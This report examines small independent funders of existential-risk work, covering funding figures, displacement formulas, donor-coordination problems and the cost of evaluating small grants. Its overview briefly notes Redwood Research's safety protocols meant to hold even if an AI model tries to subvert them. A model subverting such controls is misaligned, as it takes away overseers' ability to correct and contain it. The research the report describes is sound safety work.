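# Small independent funders of existential-risk work and the gaps they fill

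## Who pays for work on existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The standard statement of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013), which argues that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such risk is worth an enormous amount. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the older examples, but at least judging by funding, the field's main worry is now advanced artificial intelligence.

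Most philanthropic money for reducing existential risks comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smaller funds and individual donors also contribute, as do regranting programmes, which give chosen individuals a budget and let them decide which grants to make. The people who run these smaller operations say they fund researchers and projects that large foundations and AI companies miss or avoid.

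### What the money buys

Technical AI safety is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on limiting the damage when they don't. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, works on limiting the damage by designing safety protocols that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on frontier models before release. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists both as past grants. It also lists some typical AI policy work, such as studies at the think tank RAND of how to enforce rules through the chips themselves and how to prevent the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

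These funders' biosecurity work focuses more on engineered threats than on natural outbreaks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists areas ranging from clean air and protective equipment, which slow transmission regardless of the pathogen, to safeguards on AI and biotechnology. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues in *Global catastrophic biological risks* that the worst possible biological catastrophes would be disproportionately bad and get disproportionately little attention.

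Nuclear policy grants are mostly about reaching a small circle of officials. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for proposals that can sit on the shelf until a political window opens, for training experts who may go into government, and for unofficial talks between rival powers. (In the jargon, "Track 2" talks are between private citizens, and "Track 1.5" talks add officials who attend unofficially.)

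Funders also spend a good deal of money on training more people to do this work. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Other money goes to scholarships, online courses, and "career transition" grants for people switching fields.

### Why donors pay for it

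There is little market for reducing extinction risk because the benefit goes to everyone, so neither firms nor countries have much reason to pay for their own share. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2017) called disaster risk reduction a global public good in which individual nations will tend to underinvest. In a lecture on the economics of extinction risk, a minister at the Australian Treasury (2026) described the same problem and a second one, that much of the loss would fall on later generations, who can't vote or pay.

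Competition worsens the incentives in AI and biotechnology. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), companies at the frontier gain quickly from more capable technology, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that governments won't move as fast as donors on AI guardrails and that their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. In his view, Redwood and similar organisations "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

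These arguments come mostly from funders, who have an interest in making them, so they deserve some skepticism. The public-good argument is standard economics and hard to dispute, but it predicts only that governments will spend too little, and the shortfall varies a lot between fields. States still pay for most work on nuclear risk. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts US federal spending on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion a year, against roughly $45 million a year from philanthropists worldwide. Donors add work that governments can't or won't do themselves. Longview's favourite precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where philanthropic money brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain. By Longview's account, the conferences helped shape the 1963 test ban treaty. AI safety research outside the companies' own laboratories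 depends much more heavily on donors.

There is also a philosophical reason for private funding. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and one prominent longtermist argument for preventing catastrophes is that extinction would keep an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley note in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that this argument has limitations, which are especially serious when it is applied to what democratic governments should do. Private donors don't have to win a vote, and Berger similarly told Smith that supporting a cause with a strong ethical case but no majority or market behind it is "exactly the right role" for philanthropy.

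### The kinds of funder

Manifund, itself a small funder, tracks who pays for AI safety in its running digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Most of the organisations in it fit one of seven descriptions, though some fit imperfectly.

- Large foundations employ specialists who mostly go looking for grants themselves. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Cari Tuna. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that other donors supplied over $200 million of the $1 billion or more that it directed across all causes in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic AI safety research on a far smaller scale.
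- Donor advisers mainly steer other people's money. Longview Philanthropy investigates grants and recommends them to clients, preferably ones giving at least $1 million a year, and runs private funds for anyone giving over $100,000. Coefficient now advises outside donors as well.
- Pooled funds open to the public take gifts of any size. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes one, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025 (about $690 each) and which Longview is now closing. The Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known example until it closed in August 2026; the Transformative AI Fund has taken its place. The Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also pool money, but from a smaller circle of donors.
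- Single-donor funds spend one fortune. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was in practice the fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, until Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Its S-process has evaluators state how much they value further money to each project, and software turns their answers into grants. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, runs a variant for several donors at once. In Berlin, the technology investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments, seeks no donations and probably belongs somewhere near here.
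- Regranting programmes delegate the choice. Manifund has run one for AI safety every year since 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). BlueDot Impact is a close relative: a training organisation, with Coefficient among its backers, that now hands out small grants by the hundred.
- Company-backed funds carry AI developers' money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+" in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a much bigger newcomer.
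- Government programmes are fewer, and often not purely governmental. The Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute offers grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more. UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives its size as £27 million, of which £5.6 million is OpenAI's, with a first round of 60 projects in eight countries.

A single grantee can draw on nearly all of these funders. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Frontier Model Forum's fund among the principal supporters.

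### Who gives how much

Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026 cover AI safety only. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents working on AI safety, and a dash means Manifund has no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | $200M | 18 |
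| Macroscopic | $30M | – | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| AISTOF | ~$15M | – | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | ~$0 | ~0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | ~$10M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

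The 2025 column totals about $566 million, of which Coefficient's share is roughly 72%. The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share drops to 54%.

Neither percentage is very reliable beyond its first digit. Rows overlap because some funders give through others. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and AISTOF makes some of its grants on Manifund. Several entries are estimates. Longview's 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page it has since taken down, and AISTOF doesn't publish yearly totals. Astralis and GTR have no 2025 figure, which slightly inflates Coefficient's share for that year. The fall to 54% also depends partly on the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without that row, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62%.

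Still, Coefficient's own numbers point the same way. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million in 2024 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, then $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. (The 2025 figure differs from the table because Manifund added up two of Coefficient's published grant lists, which cover a somewhat different set of grants.)

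Average grant sizes differ widely among these organisations. In 2025 Coefficient's average grant was about $1.8 million, though its grants run from $12,000 to $160 million. SFF's average was about $390,000, from $34.33 million across 88 grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund's was about $58,000. The Long-Term Future Fund made fewer grants in 2025 than the 100 to 200 a year it used to make, but its grants were small in earlier years too. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017, or around $43,000 each. BlueDot's "rapid grants" are smaller still, at about $3,000.

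Funding is also less concentrated when measured by number of grants than by dollars. Among the five funders in the table with nonzero figures for both in 2025, Coefficient gave 89% of the money but made 45% of the grants. Manifund backed 144 projects, well over half of Coefficient's count, on about 1.5% of Coefficient's budget. Someone looking for a first $40,000 therefore faces a much less concentrated field than an organisation looking for its next $4 million.

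Much less money is available outside AI. Coefficient's biosecurity grants totaled $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Many of the smaller funders offer little for non-AI work. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, for example, excludes biosecurity and nuclear work unless it relates to AI.

Nuclear philanthropy is smaller still, and it lost its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation. Longview dates that exit to 2020, but MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says the programme ran until December 2023, with a last $30 million committed from 2021 on. A consortium of five funders, including Longview and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, has since tried to revive the field. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications. The consortium considered more than $68 million in proposals promising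 and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of that amount.

### What counts as small

Here, a small funder is one that gives less than about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gives to existential-risk work each year. Counting both AI and biosecurity funding, that threshold is about $47 million for 2025 and at least $115 million for 2026. Longview is above it in both years, and the OpenAI Foundation will be too if it spends as much as Manifund expects. SFF and every funder below it in the table are small.

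Macroscopic and Astralis are borderline. Each is listed at $100 million for 2026, which is just under the cutoff for small funders, or exactly at it if one counts only AI. Both will probably fall below it, since Macroscopic's figure is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare and other causes, and Astralis had mobilised a little over $60 million by August. Small funders account for about 11% of the 2026 money without these two and 22% with them.

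This definition is relative, which produces some odd results. SFF nearly doubled its giving between 2025 and 2026, to a level above the 2025 threshold, but it still counts as small because Coefficient grew faster. All the world's nuclear risk philanthropy combined would also count as a small funder.

Small funders also aren't necessarily independent. An independent funder is one whose money and final decisions don't come from the field's largest donor or from AI developers. Independence is a matter of degree. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, so SFF is less independent of Good Ventures' founders than it was a year ago. Astralis is larger, but it draws on more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

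### Timeline

- 2017: The Centre for Effective Altruism starts the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, a project that Berger co-founded in 2011, becomes an independent organisation, as Coefficient Giving's *Alexander Berger* records.
- 2018: The barrister Natalie Cargill founds Longview Philanthropy.
- 2019: SFF and Macroscopic begin, the latter as the Center for Emerging Risk Research.
- 2022: BlueDot Impact opens as a training organisation. The FTX Future Fund launches, and ends when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapses.
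- 2023: Manifund, AISTOF and the foundation behind the GTR fund start work. The Frontier Model Forum sets up its AI Safety Fund.
- 2025: The nuclear consortium launches in April with $10.2 million, as reported in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The UK announces the Alignment Project that summer. The OpenAI Foundation takes its present form, and in November Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
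- 2026: Lightcone Commons launches in July, the Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund in August, and the GTR AI Safety Fund opens in September.

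## What counts as a gap in funding

Small funders mostly justify themselves by the gaps they fill. In this report, a funding gap is work that is worth funding by a stated standard and that no other funder would support in time. People often confuse a gap with an unfunded project, an underfunded field or a rejected applicant.

An unfunded project is a gap only if it is good enough to fund and no money is already on its way. Funders disagree about which work is worth paying for, so anyone who claims a gap also has to say what standard they are using.

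A field is underfunded when its total funding is too low. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. The same climate money is only five to eight times the $1.85 billion in Manifund's 2026 column. Neither ratio shows whether a particular project is waiting for money, and sometimes none is. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a hiring appeal by a member of Coefficient's AI staff, describes dozens of projects that ought to exist, many of which had attracted no good applications. It also predicts that each unfilled grantmaking post will leave millions of dollars to "just sit in an account for another year". A field in that state is short of founders and grant investigators, and a further donation to Coefficient would mostly wait behind money it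 hasn't yet spent.

Rejections are weak evidence too, because they depend on the funder's budget. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the Long-Term Future Fund had an acceptance rate of 37% from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when the money available to the whole field fell. Under the new bar, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It later ran short of money itself and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar. The same proposal could therefore be accepted in spring 2022 and rejected a year later. The grants on hold were probably the closest to real gaps, since the fund had judged them worth funding but couldn't afford them, though other funders may have paid for some of them.

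### Displacement and the formula

That last possibility is displacement, in which one funder's grant replaces money that another would have given and frees that money for other uses. (Grantmakers call it "funging", from "fungible".) In an example from *Giving Multipliers*, a report for Founders Pledge (Flynn-Do, 2022), a charity can use $100, and a rich benefactor will make sure it gets $100. If a second donor gives $50, the charity still ends up with $100, and the benefactor has $50 left over. The second donor has in effect paid for whatever the benefactor does with that $50.

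Usually nobody knows whether the benefactor would have paid, so the calculation needs a probability. Say a grant does v units of good per dollar, another funder would have paid with probability q, and that funder's freed dollar does u. Then the expected effect of the grant is

(1 − q)v + qu per dollar.

The grant gets full credit for the work with probability 1 − q, where q is the probability that someone else would have paid for it anyway. If someone else would have, the grant gets credit only for freeing that funder's money for other uses.

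Suppose a grant does 5 units of good if nobody else would have funded the project (v = 5) and 1 unit if someone else would have (u = 1). If the probability q that someone else would have funded it is 0.2, the grant's expected effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If q is 0.9, it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The project is equally good in both cases, but the donor's expected effect is three times as large when others are unlikely to fund it.

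The value of u gets less attention than it deserves. Displacing another funder does little harm if that funder has good alternatives. If its next choice is nearly as good, say u = 4, the grant is worth 4.1 even at q = 0.9. Flynn-Do works out the limiting case, in which a community of funders agree about everything and act as if they shared one budget. An outside donation to any project above the community's bar then does exactly as much good as funding the next project at the bar, no matter how good the project that received the donation is.

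Flynn-Do doesn't think real funders behave quite like this. Funders disagree about what is cost-effective, and some hear of opportunities that others don't, so a project needs to appeal to only one of them. A donation also rarely displaces other funding one for one. Some funders won't cover a whole budget, so an early donor can attract more money.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, uses the same parts in its grant decisions. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy season. In Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, GiveWell thinks there's a 20% chance that one of the two big malaria funders would pay in its place. In Togo it thinks the chance is 65%. It values the Global Fund's freed money at about 14% of the programme's own value. Setting v at 1 and u at 0.14, a dollar is worth 0.83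 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo, so displacement by itself roughly halves the case for Togo. (GiveWell's full estimates are further apart, at about 30 and 11 times the value of giving people cash, because the two places differ in other ways.)

### Why q is hard to know

GiveWell is about as well placed to estimate q as anyone, because it funds similar programmes year after year and talks to the other malaria funders. But when a reader asked where a figure like 20% came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that such estimates were "necessarily subjective guesses".

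A small existential-risk funder could partly check its estimate of q by tracking what happens to the projects it rejects. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) put q at about 60% for bednet distributions, drawing on what had happened to distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but didn't fund, some of which other funders had picked up. This method would probably understate q for the grants a funder approves, because a project that persuades one funder is more likely to persuade another.

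The guess is harder for existential-risk work because a new research group has few precedents, and whether anyone else would pay often depends on one organisation and how busy its staff are that quarter. "In time" also matters in the definition. Suppose Coefficient would approve a project nine months from now. If the project has a year's reserves, q is close to 1, but if its only researcher will take another job in three months, q is effectively zero.

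Asking the other funder doesn't settle it either, because they may have reasons not to answer honestly. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she'd rather keep her money for something else, and the same is true of Bob. So neither has an incentive to be honest about their plans.

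A good project can go unfunded when each donor expects the other to pay. Suppose the charity does 5 units of good per dollar. Alice thinks her own next-best grant would do 2 and Bob's would do 1, while Bob thinks his would do 2 and Alice's would do 1. Each believes the other is 80% likely to fund the charity. By the formula, giving is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 to each of them, which is less than the 2 they expect from their own next-best grant. Both therefore decline, and the charity gets nothing even though both thought it was the best option.

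This trap depends on the funders disagreeing. If Alice thought Bob's next-best grant was as good as her own, then giving would be worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, and she'd have no reason to wait. The trap is therefore worst when funders have different tastes, which is also when having several funders is most useful.

One remedy is "splitting", where a large donor commits in advance to a fixed share of the gap and leaves the rest to others. The economist S. Nageeb Ali called this defensible in notes that Open Philanthropy (2016) published, partly because the large donor moves first and doesn't have to negotiate with every small donor. But Carl Shulman pointed out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that small donors can still displace some of the large donor's later giving. Suppose the large donor pays half of each year's gap and any unfilled remainder carries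 over. If a small donor gives an extra $10 this year, next year's gap is $10 smaller and the large donor pays $5 less.

### Five causes of gaps

A commenter on the hiring appeal, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, questioned why well-known organisations still need money if Coefficient, the biggest funder in the field, can't spend its money fast enough. The commenter named five organisations that could each usefully absorb another $10 million, including MATS and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The commenter asked why Coefficient couldn't find such grants if SFF could do so in a month or two of part-time work. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

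The Coefficient grantmaker offered several explanations. A grantee might be trying to diversify its funders, or it might have uses for the money that were good but below Coefficient's bar. It might also have gained room for more funding since Coefficient last looked, or be waiting for renewal. These explanations and two causes that come up elsewhere give the following rough categories of gaps.

- Size. The grant is too small to be worth a large funder's attention, given what it costs to evaluate.
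- Timing. The large funder would say yes, but too late.
- Scope. The large funder, or the donor behind it, has decided not to pay for that kind of work, whatever its quality.
- Judgement. The large funder has considered the work and thinks less of it than the small funder does.
- Identity. The grantee needs money from somebody else, because of who the large funder is or how much it already gives.

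Judgement differs from the other four items in this list, where a small funder can accept the large funder's view of v and still find that q is low. With judgement, q is low because a well-informed funder doesn't think v is high, which is some evidence that v isn't high. A small funder that sees a rejection by Coefficient should probably lower its own estimate of v a little before deciding that it has found a gap. How much depends on the reason for the rejection, which the applicant often doesn't know.

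Timing gaps are the easiest to overcount. A bridging grant that keeps a team together for six months may be very valuable, but it shouldn't get credit for the years of work that a large funder then pays for, except to the extent that the team would otherwise have dissolved.

### Coefficient's case for more funders

In the same October 2025 article, Coefficient argued that new donors could do unusually well in AI safety, citing several of these causes. Good Ventures won't fund some excellent grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. Many organisations need more varied donors. Because Coefficient and Good Ventures make up so much of the field, other funders can catch their mistakes, as when Coefficient was slow to expand technical safety grants. Coefficient also thinks the whole field has too little money for the size of the risk.

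Coefficient wrote that, because of these factors, it can typically point outside donors to grants it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Advocates of new funders often repeat this figure. The need for varied donors is worth examining before testing the figure, because a donor who helps meet that need might get two dollars of work for one.

### Caps and the implicit match

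The donor's identity matters most in policy work. Coefficient gives the examples of right-of-centre groups, which benefit from visibly right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy, which benefit from European donors. Money from the wrong donor can be worth less than its face value to such a group because it may reduce the group's influence.

A grantee may also worry about how much of its funding comes from one source. According to Coefficient, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source like Good Ventures. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, suggests asking whether anyone could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew, and thinks the answer is often no. Lewars runs an advisory business for major donors and a fund of his own, and declares the conflict of interest.

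A cap on the largest donor's share of a grantee's budget creates an implicit match. If the cap is a share s and everyone else together supplies E, the largest donor can give at most sE/(1 − s). At a cap of one half, this equals E, so each extra dollar from everyone else lets the largest donor add $1. At a cap of two thirds it could add $2, and at 80% it could add $4. Looser caps allow larger matches, but fewer grantees reach them.

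The value of a match is what the unlocked money achieves minus what it would have achieved elsewhere. If an outside dollar unlocks m dollars, its effect is v + m(v − u), where v is the value of a dollar spent on the project and u is the value an unlocked dollar would have had elsewhere. With v = 5, u = 1 and a one-for-one match, the outside dollar is worth 5 + 4 = 9. GiveWell adopted this accounting in 2017. In its toy example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives for $5,000.

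The match is real only while the cap limits the grantee's funding. Suppose a think tank could use $10 million a year and caps each donor at half its budget. If outsiders give $3 million, Coefficient can add $3 million, which leaves the think tank $4 million short. The next outside million lets Coefficient add another. Once outsiders give $5 million, the budget is full, and a sixth million replaces one of Coefficient's. There is also no match if Coefficient didn't want to give more.

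Even a real match can lead to double counting. If two donors each give a dollar only because the other does, both can truthfully say that their dollar produced two dollars of work, so together they claim four dollars when only two were given. GiveWell (2011) warned that the higher a donor's claimed leverage, the more likely it is that "someone else is in fact leveraging you".

Formal matches have the same weakness. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. In 2023 it offered to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Bergal and colleagues describe this as a transitional measure while the fund tried to become more independent. Small donors could tell whether $1 really became $3 only if they knew what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the $3.5 million.

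Published funding records suggest that some prominent research groups are far from any such cap. FAR.AI says its "over $30 million" in 2025 commitments comes from a diverse set of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal funders (the four already mentioned and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) but gives no amount for any of them. FAR.AI says there that diversified funding helps it stay independent and survive changes in the funding environment.

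In Longterm Wiki's copies of grant records, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists $28.7 million over three years, recommended by Coefficient in September 2025, and *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists another $6.65 million over two years, recommended that April. Together they come to $35.3 million, which would account for "over $30 million" without any other donor. SFF's 2025 grant, also in Longterm Wiki, was $919,000, of which $719,000 was matching-pledge money. Spread over the years they cover, the two Coefficient grants are worth about $12.9 million a year. Under a 50% cap, FAR.AI would have needed the same amount from all its other donors, or 14 times what SFF gave. FAR.AI doesn't say that it has a cap, and it can't have kept to one near 50% in 2025 unless the three remaining funders gave far more than its own total suggests.

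Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is similar. By the dated list in Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 and SFF gave it $451,000 in the same month. Coefficient has supplied about 96% of all the donations on the list that have an amount attached. (The list leaves out gifts under $70,000, and Epoch also earns money from contracts, some of them with AI companies.)

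These groups don't refute Coefficient's argument about varied donors, because they do research and the argument is mostly about policy. But they show how much outside money a serious cap would require. Redwood Research received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). To balance that one grant with money from elsewhere, Redwood would need more than SFF gave in total that year.

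### Does the 2 to 5 times estimate hold up?

The estimate comes from an article in which Coefficient recruits donors for its advisory service. Coefficient writes "we believe" and gives no calculation. Still, it probably knows these grants better than anyone else, and its claim that other people's money can do more at the margin doesn't flatter its main donor.

"At the margin" in that sentence means compared with the last grants Good Ventures makes, the ones that only just clear the bar. Berger explains that Coefficient has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar in each area does about as much good as the last dollar in any other, but that many of its best grants were far above the bar. An outside donor's grant could therefore do five times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant and still do no more than its average one.

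A field-wide shortage of money, one of Coefficient's four reasons, can't support the multiple. It makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable too, so the ratio doesn't change. The multiple has to come from the other three reasons: scope, donor identity and blind spots.

The implicit match could account for a good part of the 2 to 5 range. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar has a value of 1, an outside dollar that unlocks one of those dollars for work worth v adds v + (v − 1), or 2v − 1. This equals 2 when v is 1.5 and 5 when v is 3, so with a full match, grants 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal ones would produce the whole range. That is plausible for a strong organisation at its cap. For a grantee right at Good Ventures' bar, where v is 1, the match adds nothing, because the unlocked dollar would have done as much good elsewhere. It isn't clear how much of the range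 Coefficient attributes to matching.

The estimated multiple also describes only what Coefficient can recommend to donors who come to it for advice, and it offers tailored advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety. Someone with $5,000 can give to a pooled fund, which may or may not do as well. Donors who follow Coefficient's recommendations are relying on its judgement, so their giving can fill gaps of scope and identity but not really gaps of judgement. A small funder that finds its own grants can't assume the same multiple, because its grants might be better or much worse.

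Giving has also grown since October 2025. If Coefficient funds the best work first, its marginal grant should now be less cost-effective, which would push the multiple up, though Berger thinks the supply of good opportunities has grown too. But other donors have also been working through the grants that Good Ventures can't or won't make. In Manifund's figures, money from everyone except Coefficient rises from about $157 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation and the two funders that have no 2025 figure, it still roughly triples, while Coefficient's giving grows about 2.4 times.

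In May 2026 the Coefficient grantmaker still described outside money as scarcer than Coefficient's. Lewars quoted the 2 to 5 times estimate again in July, but offered no new evidence for it. If the 2026 figures are about right, outside money has become less scarce relative to Coefficient's since Coefficient made the estimate, and the top of the range is probably now too high for a typical outside donor. That figure may well still hold for a policy group that needs a specific kind of donor, since most of the new money doesn't come from donors of that kind.

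More funding is on the way. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had argued a year earlier that if a charity will receive a lot of money next year, a dollar is worth more to it this year. That is an argument for filling timing gaps quickly. The date matters much less for a group that won't take money from shareholders in AI companies.

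## Small grants to individuals and new projects

Valuable organisations and careers often begin with a small grant. Large funders can't evaluate small grants cheaply themselves, but they can pay an intermediary to do it, as Coefficient now does on a large scale. The cost of evaluation therefore doesn't quite show that someone else has to make these grants, which is small funders' most familiar argument.

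### Careers that began with a grant

In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund argued that it filled gaps left by larger funders. It supported early-stage AI safety researchers outside the big AI companies and people moving into existential-risk work from other careers. A typical stipend was about $100,000 a year, so $1 million paid for about ten years of one person's work. More than two thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund. By then it was making fewer grants to beginners, who had started to get help from courses and mentoring programmes, and more to mid-career people and researchers with some training.

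In an online question-and-answer session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, explained why such grants might matter. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people hurts morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. A grant gives an unproven person some months to build a portfolio that employers can judge.

Some of the clearest examples come from a career programme that Coefficient Giving ran itself for years. Its *Career development and transition funding* includes recipients' stories. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree, co-wrote a widely used test of how well AI models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, and now works at the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu, then a constitutional lawyer, spent a year learning AI governance on a first grant and began a Cambridge PhD on a second.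 Bryce Cai received living costs for a few months of self-study, dropped the plan when SecureBio offered an internship, and now works there full-time.

Coefficient chose these success stories, so they don't show how many recipients left the field. They are also weaker evidence of the grants' counterfactual effect than they seem. Cai estimates that the move into AI safety would have happened several months later without the grant, so the grant deserves credit for speeding up the move, not for the whole career.

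Other fields have a similar gap. In a study supported by Schmidt Futures, Asparouhova (2023) examined rapid grants and scout programmes in science and described an emerging "seed stage" market for early discovery and prototyping.

### What an hour of evaluation costs

The project that became Open Philanthropy tended to make fewer, larger grants because staff time was scarcer than money (Karnofsky 2015, *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*). Larger grants let the same staff give away more without more checking. The main exception was seed money of $100,000 to $250,000 for teams with little track record. Staff spent less time on these grants and hoped they would help a project raise more later. By 2020, according to Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000.

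Large funders' preference for large grants makes sense given how much money each grantmaker moves per hour. In its 2026 hiring appeal, Coefficient predicted that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Suppose that takes 1,500 hours, and that evaluating a $25,000 grant takes 10. The grantmaker would average $20,000 an hour overall, but only $2,500 an hour on the small grant. To merit the time, the small grant would have to do 8 times as much good per dollar as the grantmaker's average grant.

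In general, the multiple is hR/G, where h is the hours the grant takes, R is the dollars the grantmaker usually gives out per hour, and G is the size of the grant. When R is $20,000, the multiple falls quickly as grants get larger.

| Size of grant | Evaluation time that keeps up $20,000 an hour | Good per dollar needed if evaluation takes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 9 minutes | 67 times the usual |
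| $25,000 | 75 minutes | 8 times |
| $150,000 | 7.5 hours | 1.3 times |
| $200,000 | 10 hours | the same as usual |

Ten hours can be reasonable for a $25,000 grant, because a funder with open applications also has to read the ones it rejects. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new programme it houses, received 581 applications in its first round and divided $1 million among 33 projects. That is almost 18 applications per grant, which would take nearly 9 hours to read at half an hour each, before anyone looks more closely at the likely winners.

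The value of R is less certain. The hiring appeal also gave $100 million as a plausible figure for the first year, which would raise the multiple for a $25,000 grant to 27. Dividing the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026 by the 43 people on its AI-focused teams gives about $23 million each and a multiple of 6. Older figures are much lower. Raemon (2019), in *What's the median amount a grantmaker gives per year?*, reports Vipul Naik's calculation that three large foundations, including Open Philanthropy, gave away $1,000 to $3,000 per hour of staff time. Naik counted every employee, not only grantmakers, and on that basis Coefficient's AI work now comes to roughly $6,700 an hour. The opportunity cost of its staff time has therefore probably at least doubled.

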